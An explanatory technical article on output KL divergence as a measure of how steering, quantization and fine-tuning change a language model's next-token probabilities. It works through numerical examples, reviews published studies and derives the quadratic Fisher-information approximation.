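# Output KL divergence as a measure of how much an intervention changes a language model, and its quadratic (Fisher) approximation

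## Interventions, next-token probabilities and KL divergence

A language model reads a piece of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Researchers often intervene on a model, for example by adding a vector to its internal state or rounding its weights, and want to know how much difference this made. Output KL divergence measures the difference by comparing the model's next-token probabilities before and after the intervention. It is named after Solomon Kullback and Richard Leibler, who introduced the quantity in 1951. For weak interventions, the divergence grows approximately with the square of the intervention's strength, at a rate set by a Fisher information matrix.

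An intervention here is a deliberate change to a model's activations or weights whose effect on the output is measured. Activations are the numbers a model computes as it processes a particular text to make a prediction. Weights are the numbers it learned in training, and they are the same for every text.

### From activations to probabilities

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each position in the text, the model keeps a running vector, which *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the residual stream. It starts as the embedding of the token at that position, a vector learned during training. Each layer reads from the stream, computes something, and adds the result back in, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all earlier layers. The vector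 has 768 entries in GPT-2 Small, the 2019 OpenAI model used in much of this work, and 4,096 in Llama-3-8B.

This additive design makes the residual stream a convenient place to intervene. A researcher can add a vector to it, just as a layer does, and later layers take the sum as input.

After the last layer the model turns the vector into a prediction. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe the steps. The model normalizes the vector, which means putting its entries on a standard scale, and multiplies it by a large table called the unembedding matrix. Out come the logits, one score per vocabulary token. The softmax function turns these scores z into probabilities:

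pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The probabilities depend only on differences between logits. Adding the same constant to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator by the same factor, so the probabilities don't change. Raising a single logit by 1 multiplies that token's odds against every other token by e, about 2.72.

Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens, with logits 1.946, 0.693 and 0. Their exponentials are 7, 2 and 1, which add up to 10, so the original probabilities are p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). An intervention of strength α then adds α(−1, 1, 0) to the logits. At α = 1, the exponentials become 2.575, 5.437 and 1, which add up to 9.012, so the new probabilities are q = (0.286, 0.603, 0.111). The second token has replaced the first as the most likely. The third token's probability has risen slightly, although its logit is unchanged, because the total fell. In a real model, the intervention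 usually happens many layers before the logits, and the remaining layers determine how it shifts them.

### Kinds of intervention

The typical case is the steering vector, a direction v that someone adds to the activation h in order to push the output towards some behaviour:

h′ = h + αv

A common way to choose v is to contrast pairs of inputs. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) built a gender direction by averaging the difference in activations between sentences such as "He ran home" and their counterparts such as "She ran home". The strength α controls the size of the intervention, and setting it to zero leaves the model unchanged. Shafran and Geva (2026) tried 14 values between 0.3 and 128 in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*. If v has length 1, as in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025),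 α is the distance that the activation moves. Strength can also be an angle, as when Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotate the activation towards the chosen direction while keeping its length fixed.

A researcher can also replace an activation entirely, for example with zeros or with the activation from another prompt. Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, replaced activations with their reconstructions from a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. A researcher can make such a replacement gradual by moving the activation x only part of the way towards its replacement x′, to x + α(x′ − x). Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, similarly moved activations along the direction of the reconstruction error, from length zero to well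 past the reconstruction itself.

When an edit adds a matrix ΔW to a weight matrix, scaling ΔW by a factor α makes the edit weaker or stronger. *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar experiment with random noise instead of a targeted edit. The noise was proportional to the spread of each weight matrix and increased in steps, with KL divergence and benchmark performance measured at each step. All the models kept their baseline accuracy as long as the KL divergence stayed below 0.01.

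Fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, produces another finished model, with no such setting for the strength of the change. One can scale the difference between the old and new weights afterwards, but training rarely follows a straight line between them, so the model halfway along that line may not resemble the model halfway through training.

Quantization stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model takes less memory. It has a few discrete settings, such as eight, four or two bits per weight. Output KL has become most routine in this field. llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally, includes a standard procedure for comparing a quantized model with its original. *Shifter Quantization* (2026) applies this procedure to 147,900 next-token predictions on Wikipedia text. It uses KL divergence as its main measure of quality, alongside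 the share of positions where both models give the highest probability to the same token.

KL divergence applies equally well to all of these interventions, since it is calculated from only the two sets of probabilities. The quadratic approximation applies less widely because it describes the divergence as α shrinks towards zero. A four-bit model has no α unless someone introduces one by scaling its rounding errors.

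### KL divergence

Call −log p the surprise of a token that had probability p. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. A token with probability 0.7 carries 0.357 nats of surprise, and one with probability 0.1 carries 2.303. Now suppose that tokens arrive with the original probabilities p, while an observer expects the changed probabilities q. The observer's surprise will on average be greater than it had to be, and KL divergence is the average excess:

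KL(p‖q) = Σᵢ pᵢ (log pᵢ − log qᵢ)

For the three tokens at α = 1 the sum looks like this:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original probability p | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.100 |
| Changed probability q | 0.286 | 0.603 | 0.111 |
| Extra surprise, log p − log q | 0.896 | −1.104 | −0.104 |
| Extra surprise weighted by p | 0.627 | −0.221 | −0.010 |

The last row adds up to about 0.396 nats. A single token can contribute a negative amount, as the second does here because q gives it a higher probability than p does, but the total can't be negative. The logarithm of any positive number x is at most x − 1, with equality only at x = 1. Setting x = qᵢ/pᵢ and averaging under p shows that the average of log(q/p) is at most Σq − Σp, which is zero because both sets of probabilities add up to one. That average is minus the KL divergence, so KL is at least zero, and it is zero only when q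 equals p for every token.

KL divergence depends on the order of the two distributions. The forward KL, KL(p‖q), puts the original distribution first. The reverse KL, KL(q‖p), averages under the changed probabilities and is about 0.422 nats in the example. Lee and Heimersheim report the forward KL, as does Gurnee. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (2026), a paper on quantized models, points out that the forward KL gives the most weight to errors where the original model assigns high probability. Whether the forward KL, or KL at all, suits a given purpose depends on which changes matter for it.

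KL divergence is not a distance in the mathematical sense, because it is asymmetric. It also violates the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. In the example, the KL divergence is 0.093 nats from α = 0 to α = 0.5 and 0.109 nats from α = 0.5 to α = 1. These add up to 0.201 nats (before rounding), about half of the 0.396 nats from α = 0 directly to α = 1. KL behaves more like a squared distance, for which two steps of length one give 1 + 1 = 2 and a single step of length two gives 4.

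In exact arithmetic, the KL divergence between two softmax outputs is always finite, because softmax gives every token a nonzero probability. It can become infinite when some probabilities are discarded to save space. A full set of probabilities for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which has a vocabulary of 248,320 tokens, takes about 485 kilobytes per position, so *Displacement Is Not Direction* also describes a version that keeps only the top 60 tokens, in 480 bytes. If a token is on the original model's list but not the quantized model's, its probability under the quantized model would count as zero, so the method substitutes a small fixed floor to keep the divergence finite.

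Rounding errors can make small KL values unreliable. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) tests the KL functions in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library, and finds them least reliable for the quantized models closest to their originals. One test used KL values to choose the layers that most needed protection from quantization. Calculating KL at low precision led to protecting four wrong layers, which raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%. Anyone measuring very weak interventions, where the quadratic approximation ought to be most accurate, should compute the KL at higher precision.

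### Equal lengths, unequal effects

The length of a steering vector is a poor measure of how much it changes a model's output, as logit shifts in the three-token example show. The shift (−1, 1, 0) has length 1.41 and produces a KL divergence of 0.396 nats. The shift (0, −1, 1) has the same length but changes only the logits of the two less likely tokens, and it produces 0.144 nats. Adding 0.816 to all three logits is also a shift of length 1.41, but the KL divergence is zero.

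Interventions inside a model can also leave its output unchanged. In GPT-2, every block normalizes the residual stream before using it, and the normalization begins by subtracting the average of the vector's entries. Each later normalization therefore removes any added vector whose 768 entries are all equal. The KL divergence is zero whether that vector has length 1 or 1,000, apart from rounding error.

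That is an extreme case, but ordinary directions also differ a good deal in their effect on the output. Gurnee compared each SAE reconstruction with a random vector at the same distance from the original activation. In the residual stream of GPT-2 Small, the reconstructions produced 2.2 to 4.5 times as much KL divergence as the random vectors, depending on the layer. This looked like a serious defect in the autoencoders, which is why the paper's title includes the word "pathological".

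Lee and Heimersheim's later experiments suggest that a good part of the gap came from using random vectors drawn evenly from all directions as the baseline. Real activations vary much more in some directions than in others, and GPT-2 is rather insensitive to vectors that ignore this pattern, so matching the lengths did not make the original comparison fair. Lee and Heimersheim then drew artificial activations with the same covariance as real ones (the same pattern of spread) and perturbed the model along the difference between two of them. At equal length, these perturbations generally produced KL divergences much closer to those of the reconstructions, though with considerable variation between layers.

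Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report in a footnote that the most responsive of their directions was up to about 70 times as sensitive as the least responsive, as measured by KL. This made their first plan, a single threshold for every direction, unworkable, because some directions never reached it and others crossed it almost at once. In *FishBack*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) computed the sensitivity of GPT-2 Small to very small steps in every direction and found condition numbers (the ratio of the largest sensitivity to the smallest) of around ten million. The two figures are compatible because the second compares the extremes of the whole space, which take a calculation to find, while a direction picked by other means will usually be a blend of sensitive and insensitive ones.

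The problem also affects methods that try to keep an intervention small by keeping its vector short. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) observes that a penalty on the vector's magnitude does not depend on how the vector changes the token probabilities. The penalty is therefore larger for a long vector that barely changes the probabilities than for a short one that changes them a lot.

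The effect of a vector can vary even when its strength is fixed. Shafran and Geva measured the local sensitivity of the output to movement along a direction, which they call capacity, at different positions in a short prompt about coloured boxes. For the same direction, capacity was more than three times as high at the final position as at earlier ones. A KL figure therefore applies to a particular intervention, text and position. Published figures are usually averages over a fixed set of inputs, the reference prompts. Gurnee's set contained 2 million tokens.

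## Deciding whether KL divergence measures the change you care about

Whether output KL divergence is the right measure depends on the purpose of the intervention. It suits compression well, because the compressed model should be a faithful copy of the original and any change counts as an error. Steering is meant to change one behaviour and leave the rest as they were, so KL divergence is suitable if the researcher also measures the target behaviour. If the worry is that an intervention has made a dangerous answer possible, the change that matters may be in a single token that is still very unlikely, and KL divergence can miss it almost entirely.

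### The case for KL divergence

KL divergence depends on the probabilities of all tokens, including those the model rarely picks. At α = 0.6 in the three-token example, the probabilities are (0.453, 0.429, 0.118). The first token is still the most likely, so comparing top tokens would show no change, but the second token's probability has more than doubled and the KL divergence is 0.136 nats.

Like any measure calculated from probabilities, KL divergence is also unaffected by a constant added to every logit.

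Processing the output further can never increase the KL divergence (the data-processing inequality). For example, if the first two tokens are "big" and "large" and a program treats them as the same word, the KL divergence at α = 1 falls from 0.396 nats to 0.0006, because the intervention only changes their combined probability from 0.9 to 0.889. Other processing, such as passing the token to a classifier, might lower the divergence less. So if the KL divergence is small, the distribution of anything computed from the next token has also changed little.

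Pinsker's inequality puts a number on this guarantee. It concerns the total variation distance (TV), which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of probabilities. TV is also the largest change in the probability of any group of tokens. The inequality is:

TV ≤ √(KL / 2)

A KL divergence of 0.1 nats allows a total variation of at most about 0.22. If tokens that begin a refusal had a combined probability of 30% before the intervention, they must have between 8% and 52% afterward. In the example at α = 1, total variation is 0.414 and the bound is 0.445. The bound is uninformative once KL reaches 2 nats, where it equals 1, the largest possible total variation.

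In practice, total variation tends to stay well below the maximum allowed by Pinsker's inequality. Felicio (2026), in *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, compared 19 open models with 802 compressed or otherwise perturbed copies. Total variation per token was typically 0.44 to 0.51 times the square root of KL, compared with a maximum of 0.71. At a KL of 0.1 nats, total variation would be about 0.14 to 0.16.

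KL divergence also adds up over the tokens of a response, unlike total variation. It grows smoothly from zero as an intervention gets stronger, which the quadratic approximation requires, whereas total variation has a sharp corner at zero.

### What other measures miss

Each of the common alternatives leaves something out.

| Measure | Value in the example at α = 1 | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
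| Length of the logit shift | 1.41 | How much the output responds to that direction |
| Total variation | 0.414 | Large relative changes in small probabilities |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.098 nats | Differences between very large changes |
| Top-token agreement | None | Changes that leave the same token on top |
| Perplexity | Depends on the text | Changes that cancel out over the text |
| Task accuracy | Depends on the question | Gains and losses that cancel out |

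Total variation is easy to interpret, but it treats all probability changes of the same absolute size alike. A token whose probability falls from 0.501 to 0.500 counts as much as one whose probability falls from 0.001 to zero, even though the model can no longer sample the second token.

Jensen-Shannon divergence is the mean of the KL divergences from each distribution to the average of the two. It is symmetric, and it stays finite even when a token's probability falls to zero. But it can't exceed 0.693 nats, so very large changes all score about the same. For weak interventions it is close to a quarter of the KL divergence, as in the example, so it adds little information.

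Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. It is the measure that matters if the model always picks its most likely token, but it can change abruptly. In the example, the top token matches the original model's at α = 0.6 but not at α = 0.65, although KL rises only from 0.136 to 0.161 nats.

Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a given text, with lower values for better predictions. Its logarithm is the average surprise of the tokens that occur. Suppose the text contains the first and second tokens once each, and the example's probabilities apply at both positions. The intervention at α = 1 lowers the perplexity from 2.67 to 2.41, an apparent improvement, although the KL divergence at each position is 0.396 nats. On text drawn from the original model, log perplexity would rise on average by exactly the forward KL, but most evaluations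 use text written by people.

Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, found this kind of cancellation in quantized models. The changes in token log probabilities looked like symmetric noise, with rises and falls roughly balancing out. Even large noise of this kind leaves perplexity unchanged, and they recommended reporting KL divergence alongside perplexity.

Felicio's results are good evidence for using total variation to predict changes in the top token. Across the 802 copies, the share of positions where the top token changed was typically 1.05 times the total variation, with no fitted constant. Predicting that share from KL divergence required taking its square root and multiplying by a factor that varied fourfold between models and texts.

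Much of that variation came from averaging. Suppose two texts both have an average KL of 0.01 nats per token. In one, every token contributes 0.01 nats, and Pinsker's inequality limits the average total variation to at most 0.071. In the other, one token in a hundred contributes 1 nat and the rest contribute nothing, so the average total variation is at most 0.007. Maths solutions resemble the second text, because most of their tokens are nearly certain and a few contribute most of the divergence.

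KL is more reliable for comparisons on the same model and text. Felicio compared pairs whose rates of changed top tokens differed by at least 10%. KL put 0.2% of these pairs in the wrong order when the model and text were the same, and 11% across different models and texts. Total variation put 1% in the wrong order across different models and texts.

### Forward and reverse KL

Forward KL weights each token by its original probability, so it rises steeply when tokens that were likely under the original model become unlikely. Reverse KL weights each token by its probability after the intervention, so it rises steeply when tokens that were very unlikely become likely. The table shows what happens when one token's probability changes and the other tokens keep their relative proportions.

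| Change in the token's probability | Forward KL (nats) | Reverse KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| From 0.1 to 0.001 | 0.367 | 0.100 |
| From 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.100 | 0.367 |
| From 0.001 to 0.000001 | 0.0059 | 0.0010 |
| From 0.000001 to 0.001 | 0.0010 | 0.0059 |

The difference between forward and reverse KL can be arbitrarily large. If an intervention reduces a token's probability from 0.1 to zero, forward KL is infinite and reverse KL is 0.105 nats. If it instead raises a token's probability from zero to 0.1, reverse KL is infinite and forward KL is 0.105 nats.

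Forward KL suits interventions that should preserve what the model already does, such as compression. Felicio chose it to measure how compression disturbed the original model's own decisions. Reverse KL is better for checking whether an intervention has introduced new behavior. In *Steering Without Side Effects*, Stickland, Lyzhov and colleagues (2024) used it in training to keep a steered model's answers close to the original's.

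The choice of direction also depends partly on convenience. Estimating reverse KL from samples requires text generated by the changed model. Reinforcement learning produces such text anyway, so the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) associates reinforcement learning with reverse KL. A researcher who has both complete sets of next-token probabilities can calculate either direction exactly, with almost no extra computation. The two directions nearly agree for weak interventions, so a large gap between them is a sign that the intervention is not weak, at least for some tokens.

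### Rare tokens

In the last row of the table, a token becomes a thousand times more likely, rising from one in a million to one in a thousand. Even if that token begins instructions for making a weapon, the forward KL is only about 0.001 nats. Nearly all of this comes from the other tokens, which together lost a thousandth of their probability. The forward KL would be almost the same if the token had started at one in a billion.

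Reverse KL is about six times as large, at 0.006 nats, and it does depend on the token's starting probability. It would be 0.013 nats if the token had started at one in a billion. Someone using the 0.01-nat threshold from the noise experiments described earlier would still accept the rise from one in a million, whichever direction of KL they used.

The practical effect may be large. If the token had a one-in-a-thousand chance at every position of a 500-token response, it would appear at least once in 39% of responses, compared with 0.05% if the chance were one in a million. In general, a forward KL of 0.01 nats at a position allows a token's probability to rise from almost zero to about 1%.

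KL divergence has this problem in either direction, because it is an average in which rare tokens have little weight. If a particular token matters, it is better to track its probability directly, preferably on a logarithmic scale, where a thousandfold rise is easy to see.

### Does KL divergence predict forgetting?

A model often loses old skills when it learns new ones. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for a measurement that would predict how much it forgets. They fine-tuned dozens of copies of Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on maths, science questions or tool use, with different settings. Some learned by supervised fine-tuning, which imitates given answers, and others by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct answers. They measured forgetting as the drop in performance on six unrelated benchmarks, including tests of general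 knowledge and programming.

The models trained by reinforcement learning forgot less, even when they did equally well on the new task. Their outputs also diverged less from the original model's, as measured by forward KL on prompts from the new task. A quadratic fit of forgetting against KL had an R² of 0.71.

Shenfeld and colleagues then ran a cleaner test on a small image classifier that had learned to recognise both handwritten digits and clothing. They trained it further to tell odd digits from even ones and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Forward KL now gave an R² of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for reverse KL and 0.80 for total variation. Changes in weights gave values between 0.34 and 0.58, and changes in activations gave values between 0.52 and 0.55.

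These are correlations, but one experiment gives better evidence that KL matters, because the researchers chose the training labels specifically to reduce it. Any even digit counted as a correct label for an image of an even digit, so many different sets of labels would have solved the task. The researchers worked out which set required the smallest KL divergence from the original model. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They still had no explanation of how a larger shift on the new task damages old skills.

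The 0.96 is for the image classifier, though the textbook mentioned above quotes it as if it applied to fine-tuning in general. Later results for language models have been weaker than even the 0.71. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and the drop on other tasks, across models, methods and datasets, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.27 for a straight line. The paper estimated KL from only 100 examples, which may have weakened the relationship.

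*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) gives mixed evidence on whether KL tracks forgetting. It compares several ways of teaching new knowledge to two language models. On one dataset, higher KL went with moderately more forgetting of instruction-following and maths, but on a biomedical dataset the correlation was often negative. Each correlation used only six measurements, so both results are weak evidence.

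One explanation for the disagreement is that the researchers measured KL on the new task, but the forgetting happened on old ones. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that KL on text from the old task bounds how much performance on that task can fall. KL on the new task's prompts gives such a bound only if the two kinds of text are similar enough. New-task KL worked in *RL's Razor*, but it may not work in other settings, so it is worth also measuring KL on examples of the old task when they are available.

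### Changed answers in compressed models

KL divergence is most clearly suited to measuring the effect of compression, because a compressed model is meant to reproduce the original. Dutta and colleagues tested six quantization schemes on seven benchmarks. Accuracy generally moved by no more than 2 percentage points, but up to 13.6% of answers changed from right to wrong or the reverse. KL divergence tracked these changes closely, with a rank correlation of 0.981 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

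Nearly as many answers improved as got worse because the gap between the model's first and second choices was smaller when its first choice was wrong. On MMLU, this gap averaged 0.434 for Llama2-70b's incorrect answers and 0.758 for its correct ones, so noise could change a wrong answer more easily. One 4-bit scheme changed 13.2% of the wrong answers and 5.0% of the right ones. Some of the changed wrong answers became right, which largely offset the losses.

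A model is not necessarily worse if some of its answers change from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, so the correlation between KL and changed answers doesn't show that KL measures damage. Dutta and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to grade longer conversations on a ten-point scale. Llama2-70b's score fell from 7.43 to 7.02 under the same 4-bit scheme, but some smaller models scored higher after quantization, which the researchers attributed to noise in the grading.

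*Displacement Is Not Direction* examines damage more directly, by testing 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B on a range of benchmarks. Its authors work partly at ByteShape, a company that publishes quantized models, including one in the comparison. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither statistically significant.

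If compression changes the correctness of 10 answers out of 100, the score can move by anything from −10 to +10 points. KL predicts the number of changed answers much better than it predicts whether they become right or wrong. Among the Qwen versions close to the original, its correlation with the number of changed answers was 0.94. Badly damaged models are easier to rank because most of their changes are for the worse.

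The lack of a correlation among versions close to the original model is less conclusive than it looks, because the researchers chose the KL cutoff so that the correlation below it would not be significant. They found similar results when they repeated the analysis on all versions that kept at least 99% of the original score, but versions with nearly equal scores leave little to predict apart from noise. The groups were also small, at 16 to 22 versions. The evidence supports rejecting a compressed model because its KL is high, but not choosing between two models because of a small difference between low KL values.

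*Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models* reports a smoother relationship, with accuracy falling roughly in line with KL for small changes. Accuracy fell first on maths and code, and held up best on finding information in long texts. Those experiments varied only the amount of noise. *Displacement Is Not Direction* compares versions made by different methods and shows that their accuracy can differ greatly at the same KL. At 0.10 nats on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, removing the smallest weights lowered Gemma-3-4B's accuracy by 33.3 points, while Wanda, another way of choosing which weights to remove, raised it by 4.8 points.

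### Side effects of steering

Steering is a harder case because a successful steering vector is supposed to change the output. Stickland and colleagues steered Llama-2-chat-7B towards refusing harmful requests. Vectors strong enough to improve safety also made the model's answers to ordinary questions worse, in some cases by about one point out of ten.

They then trained the model to keep its steered output close to the original output on ordinary requests, using the reverse KL as the penalty. The resulting system reduced the success of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) by 44% compared with the original model, while its score on ordinary questions fell by only 1.5%. This suggests that KL on ordinary requests captures much of the damage steering does on them. It doesn't establish how much damage a given KL implies, because the training also changed the model's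 weights.

A single total can also hide what kind of change occurred. *The Necessity for Intervention Fidelity* reports that steering meant to reduce social stereotypes suppressed stereotyped outputs in pretrained models, as intended, but mainly suppressed unrelated outputs in fine-tuned models. Both effects move probability from some tokens to others, so they could produce the same KL divergence.

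Jafari, Xue and Salim (2026), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Steering Effectiveness in Large Language Models*, tried to tell useful changes from useless ones using a different KL divergence. They turned the steering vector into a distribution over the vocabulary and measured whether the steered activations moved closer to that distribution. In two examples with the concept of Christianity, the output probabilities were almost equally spread out, but the steered activations moved towards the concept only in the example that the automated grader scored higher (0.22 against 0.11). The researchers picked these examples to illustrate the point, so the examples don't show how often the method works.

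### Separating wanted from unwanted change

The most serious objection to KL divergence is that it combines wanted and unwanted changes. If lower KL is treated as better, a steering vector that does nothing gets a perfect score of zero. Researchers can address this by measuring the intervention's success separately and using KL only on outputs or prompts that the intervention was not meant to affect. This second measurement is called off-target KL.

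One can split the output KL divergence exactly into on-target and off-target parts. Suppose the intervention in the three-token example was meant to promote the second token. If we treat the other two tokens as one, the second token's rise from 0.2 to 0.603 accounts for 0.340 nats. Within the remaining probability, the first token's share fell from 87.5% to 72.0%. The KL divergence between the old and new shares, which measures the off-target change, is 0.070 nats. Its weight is the other two tokens' original combined probability, 0.8, so it contributes 0.8 × 0.070 = 0.056 nats to the total of 0.396. An intervention that raised only the second token's logit would have had no off-target KL, because the other two tokens would have kept their proportions.

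Separating intended from off-target effects by token works when the intended change involves a known list of tokens. A broad behaviour such as politeness has no such list, so it is better to separate the effects by prompt. For example, someone steering a model to refuse harmful requests can measure off-target KL on requests for recipes, programming questions and other prompts where the answer should stay the same.

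KL divergence can also be high when the meaning has not changed. An intervention that replaces "big" with "large" may produce a KL divergence of 0.396 nats, as in the earlier example, even if no reader would mind. The problem is common in code, where many different programs do the same job. This may be one reason why KL poorly predicted success on individual programming problems in *Displacement Is Not Direction*. When exactly one of two quantized models solved a problem, it was the one with the lower KL only 42% to 49% of the time.

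This objection applies mainly to high KL values, which can come from rewording that leaves the meaning unchanged. By the data-processing inequality, the meaning of the next token can't change much if KL is low. A low KL is therefore more informative than a high one, apart from the problem of rare tokens. A researcher who finds a high value can combine tokens that mean the same thing or measure only the token that gives the final answer, but otherwise someone has to read the outputs.

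### Choosing the reference prompts

A KL divergence measures change only on the prompts used to compute it. Stickland and colleagues trained a model to keep its steered output close to the original on ordinary requests. As intended, steering still had a strong effect on jailbreaks, because these were unlike anything in the training prompts. A harmful intervention could have the same pattern, with almost no KL on ordinary text and a large effect on a few unusual requests.

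KL divergence is commonly measured on neutral text, which is a reasonable way to measure general disturbance. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses KL on neutral sentences to set the strength of its interventions, but warns that interventions with equal KL on those sentences may disrupt a particular task by different amounts. For example, Wikipedia articles rarely contain anything a model could refuse, so KL on them may be near zero even if the model has begun to refuse harmless requests.

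*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) deals with this by choosing prompts where the behaviours in question can appear. To test for changes in refusal, it includes requests with both harmful and legitimate uses, as well as harmless requests that a cautious model might wrongly refuse. A reference set for KL divergence should likewise contain ordinary text, examples of the tasks people will use the model for, and prompts that would bring out the side effects of concern.

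It is best to report these groups separately. If an intervention produces a KL of 1 nat on one prompt in a thousand and zero on the rest, the overall average is 0.001 nats. A high percentile, such as the KL that only 1% of positions exceed, helps reveal changes concentrated in a few places, but it also misses changes that affect fewer than 1% of positions.

The result also depends on which token positions are averaged. Including the user's question along with the model's answer adds predictions of words that the model never had to write. *Displacement Is Not Direction* therefore includes a version that measures KL only on the response, with the whole prompt still in context. This made little difference to its ranking of quantized models. Leaving the prompt out of the average matters more when prompts are long and answers are short, since prompt tokens can then make up most of the average.

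## Deriving the quadratic cost from the second derivative

For a weak intervention of strength α, the KL divergence is approximately

KL ≈ ½cα²

The quadratic cost c is the second derivative of the KL divergence with respect to α at α = 0. For a weak intervention, the KL divergence is roughly proportional to α², so doubling the strength roughly quadruples the divergence. Calculating c requires only the original model's next-token probabilities and the rate at which the intervention changes its logits at α = 0.

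### Why only the squared term remains

Let D(α) be the KL divergence between the original probabilities and those at strength α. If D is smooth, a Taylor expansion approximates it near zero using its value, slope and curvature there:

D(α) = D(0) + D′(0)α + ½D″(0)α² + terms in α³ and higher

At α = 0 nothing has changed, so D(0) = 0. The slope D′(0) must also be zero, because a nonzero slope would make D negative just to one side of α = 0, and KL divergence is never negative. The largest remaining term is therefore ½D″(0)α², and c is D″(0).

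The same argument works for diffusion language models, which start from masked or corrupted text and refine all positions together over many steps. *Steering Without Breaking* (Zhou, Roy and Gangadharaiah, 2026) applies it by expanding the KL divergence separately at each step.

The expansion requires the logits to change smoothly with α, as they do when an intervention adds a vector to GPT-2's residual stream. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its sub-networks, so the expansion holds only until α is large enough to change which sub-networks the model uses.

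### KL divergence and the log-partition function

The second derivative is easier to find after rewriting the KL divergence. Define the log-partition function A as the log of the sum of the exponentiated logits:

A(z) = log Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Taking the logarithm of the softmax formula gives log pᵢ = zᵢ − A(z). If an intervention adds δᵢ to each logit, then log qᵢ = zᵢ + δᵢ − A(z + δ). Subtracting one from the other and averaging under p gives

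KL(p‖q) = A(z + δ) − A(z) − Σᵢ pᵢδᵢ

This formula is exact. In the three-token example at α = 1, the exponentials add up to 10 before the intervention and 9.012 after it, so A falls from 2.303 to 2.199. The logit changes (−1, 1, 0) average −0.5 under p. The KL divergence is therefore 2.199 − 2.303 + 0.5 = 0.396 nats, as before.

Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) start from the same formula in *The Information Geometry of Softmax* and note that it has the form of a Bregman divergence, the gap between a convex function and its tangent. Here the convex function is A, and Σpᵢδᵢ is the change in A predicted by its tangent at the original logits. KL divergence is how far A rises above that tangent. This gap is zero at δ = 0, and the curvature of A determines how fast it grows.

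### The softmax Fisher matrix

The first derivative of A with respect to the logit zᵢ is exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ), which is just pᵢ. Differentiating again shows how each probability responds to each logit. Raising a token's own logit increases its probability at the rate pᵢ(1 − pᵢ), and raising another token's logit reduces it at the rate pᵢpⱼ. Together these rates form the softmax Fisher matrix:

F = diag(p) − ppᵀ

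For p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) the entries are as follows.

| | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability 1 | 0.21 | −0.14 | −0.07 |
| Probability 2 | −0.14 | 0.16 | −0.02 |
| Probability 3 | −0.07 | −0.02 | 0.09 |

Since F is the matrix of second derivatives of A, the KL divergence for a small logit change δ is about ½δᵀFδ. Write d for the logit change per unit of strength, so that δ = αd. Then

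c = dᵀFd

With d = (−1, 1, 0), the product Fd is (−0.35, 0.30, 0.05). These are the rates at which the three probabilities start to change. Multiplying each rate by the matching entry of d and adding gives 0.35 + 0.30 + 0 = 0.65. So c = 0.65 and KL ≈ 0.325α². At α = 0.1 the approximation gives 0.00325 nats, compared with an exact value of 0.00335. The approximation becomes less accurate as α grows.

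### The cost is a variance

Writing out dᵀFd gives

c = Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ² − (Σᵢ pᵢdᵢ)²

This is the variance of the logit change under the original probabilities, as *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* points out. In the example, the logit changes average −0.5 and their squares average 0.9, so the variance is 0.9 − (−0.5)² = 0.65.

An intervention therefore has a high quadratic cost when it moves the logits of likely tokens by different amounts. For example, the shifts (−1, 1, 0) and (0, −1, 1) are equally long, but their quadratic costs are 0.65 and 0.29. The second shift has a lower cost because it does not change the logit of the most likely token, and the two tokens it does affect have a combined probability of only 0.3.

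The cost also depends on how certain the model is. If the original probabilities were (0.98, 0.01, 0.01), the shift (−1, 1, 0) would have a cost of only 0.049, about a thirteenth as much, because the logit change has little variance when nearly all the probability is on one token. The same steering vector can therefore have a very small cost at most positions in a text and a much larger one at the few where the model is undecided.

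Rare tokens have little effect on c, as with KL. If a token has a probability of one in a million and an intervention raises only that token's logit, by 1 per unit of strength, then c is about 0.000001.

### Interventions at an inner layer

A steering vector αv added to an activation h reaches the logits through the remaining layers. The Jacobian J contains the first derivatives of the logits with respect to h, with one row per vocabulary token and one column per entry of the activation. For small α the logit change is about αJv, so Jv takes the place of d:

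c = (Jv)ᵀF(Jv) = vᵀGv, where G = JᵀFJ

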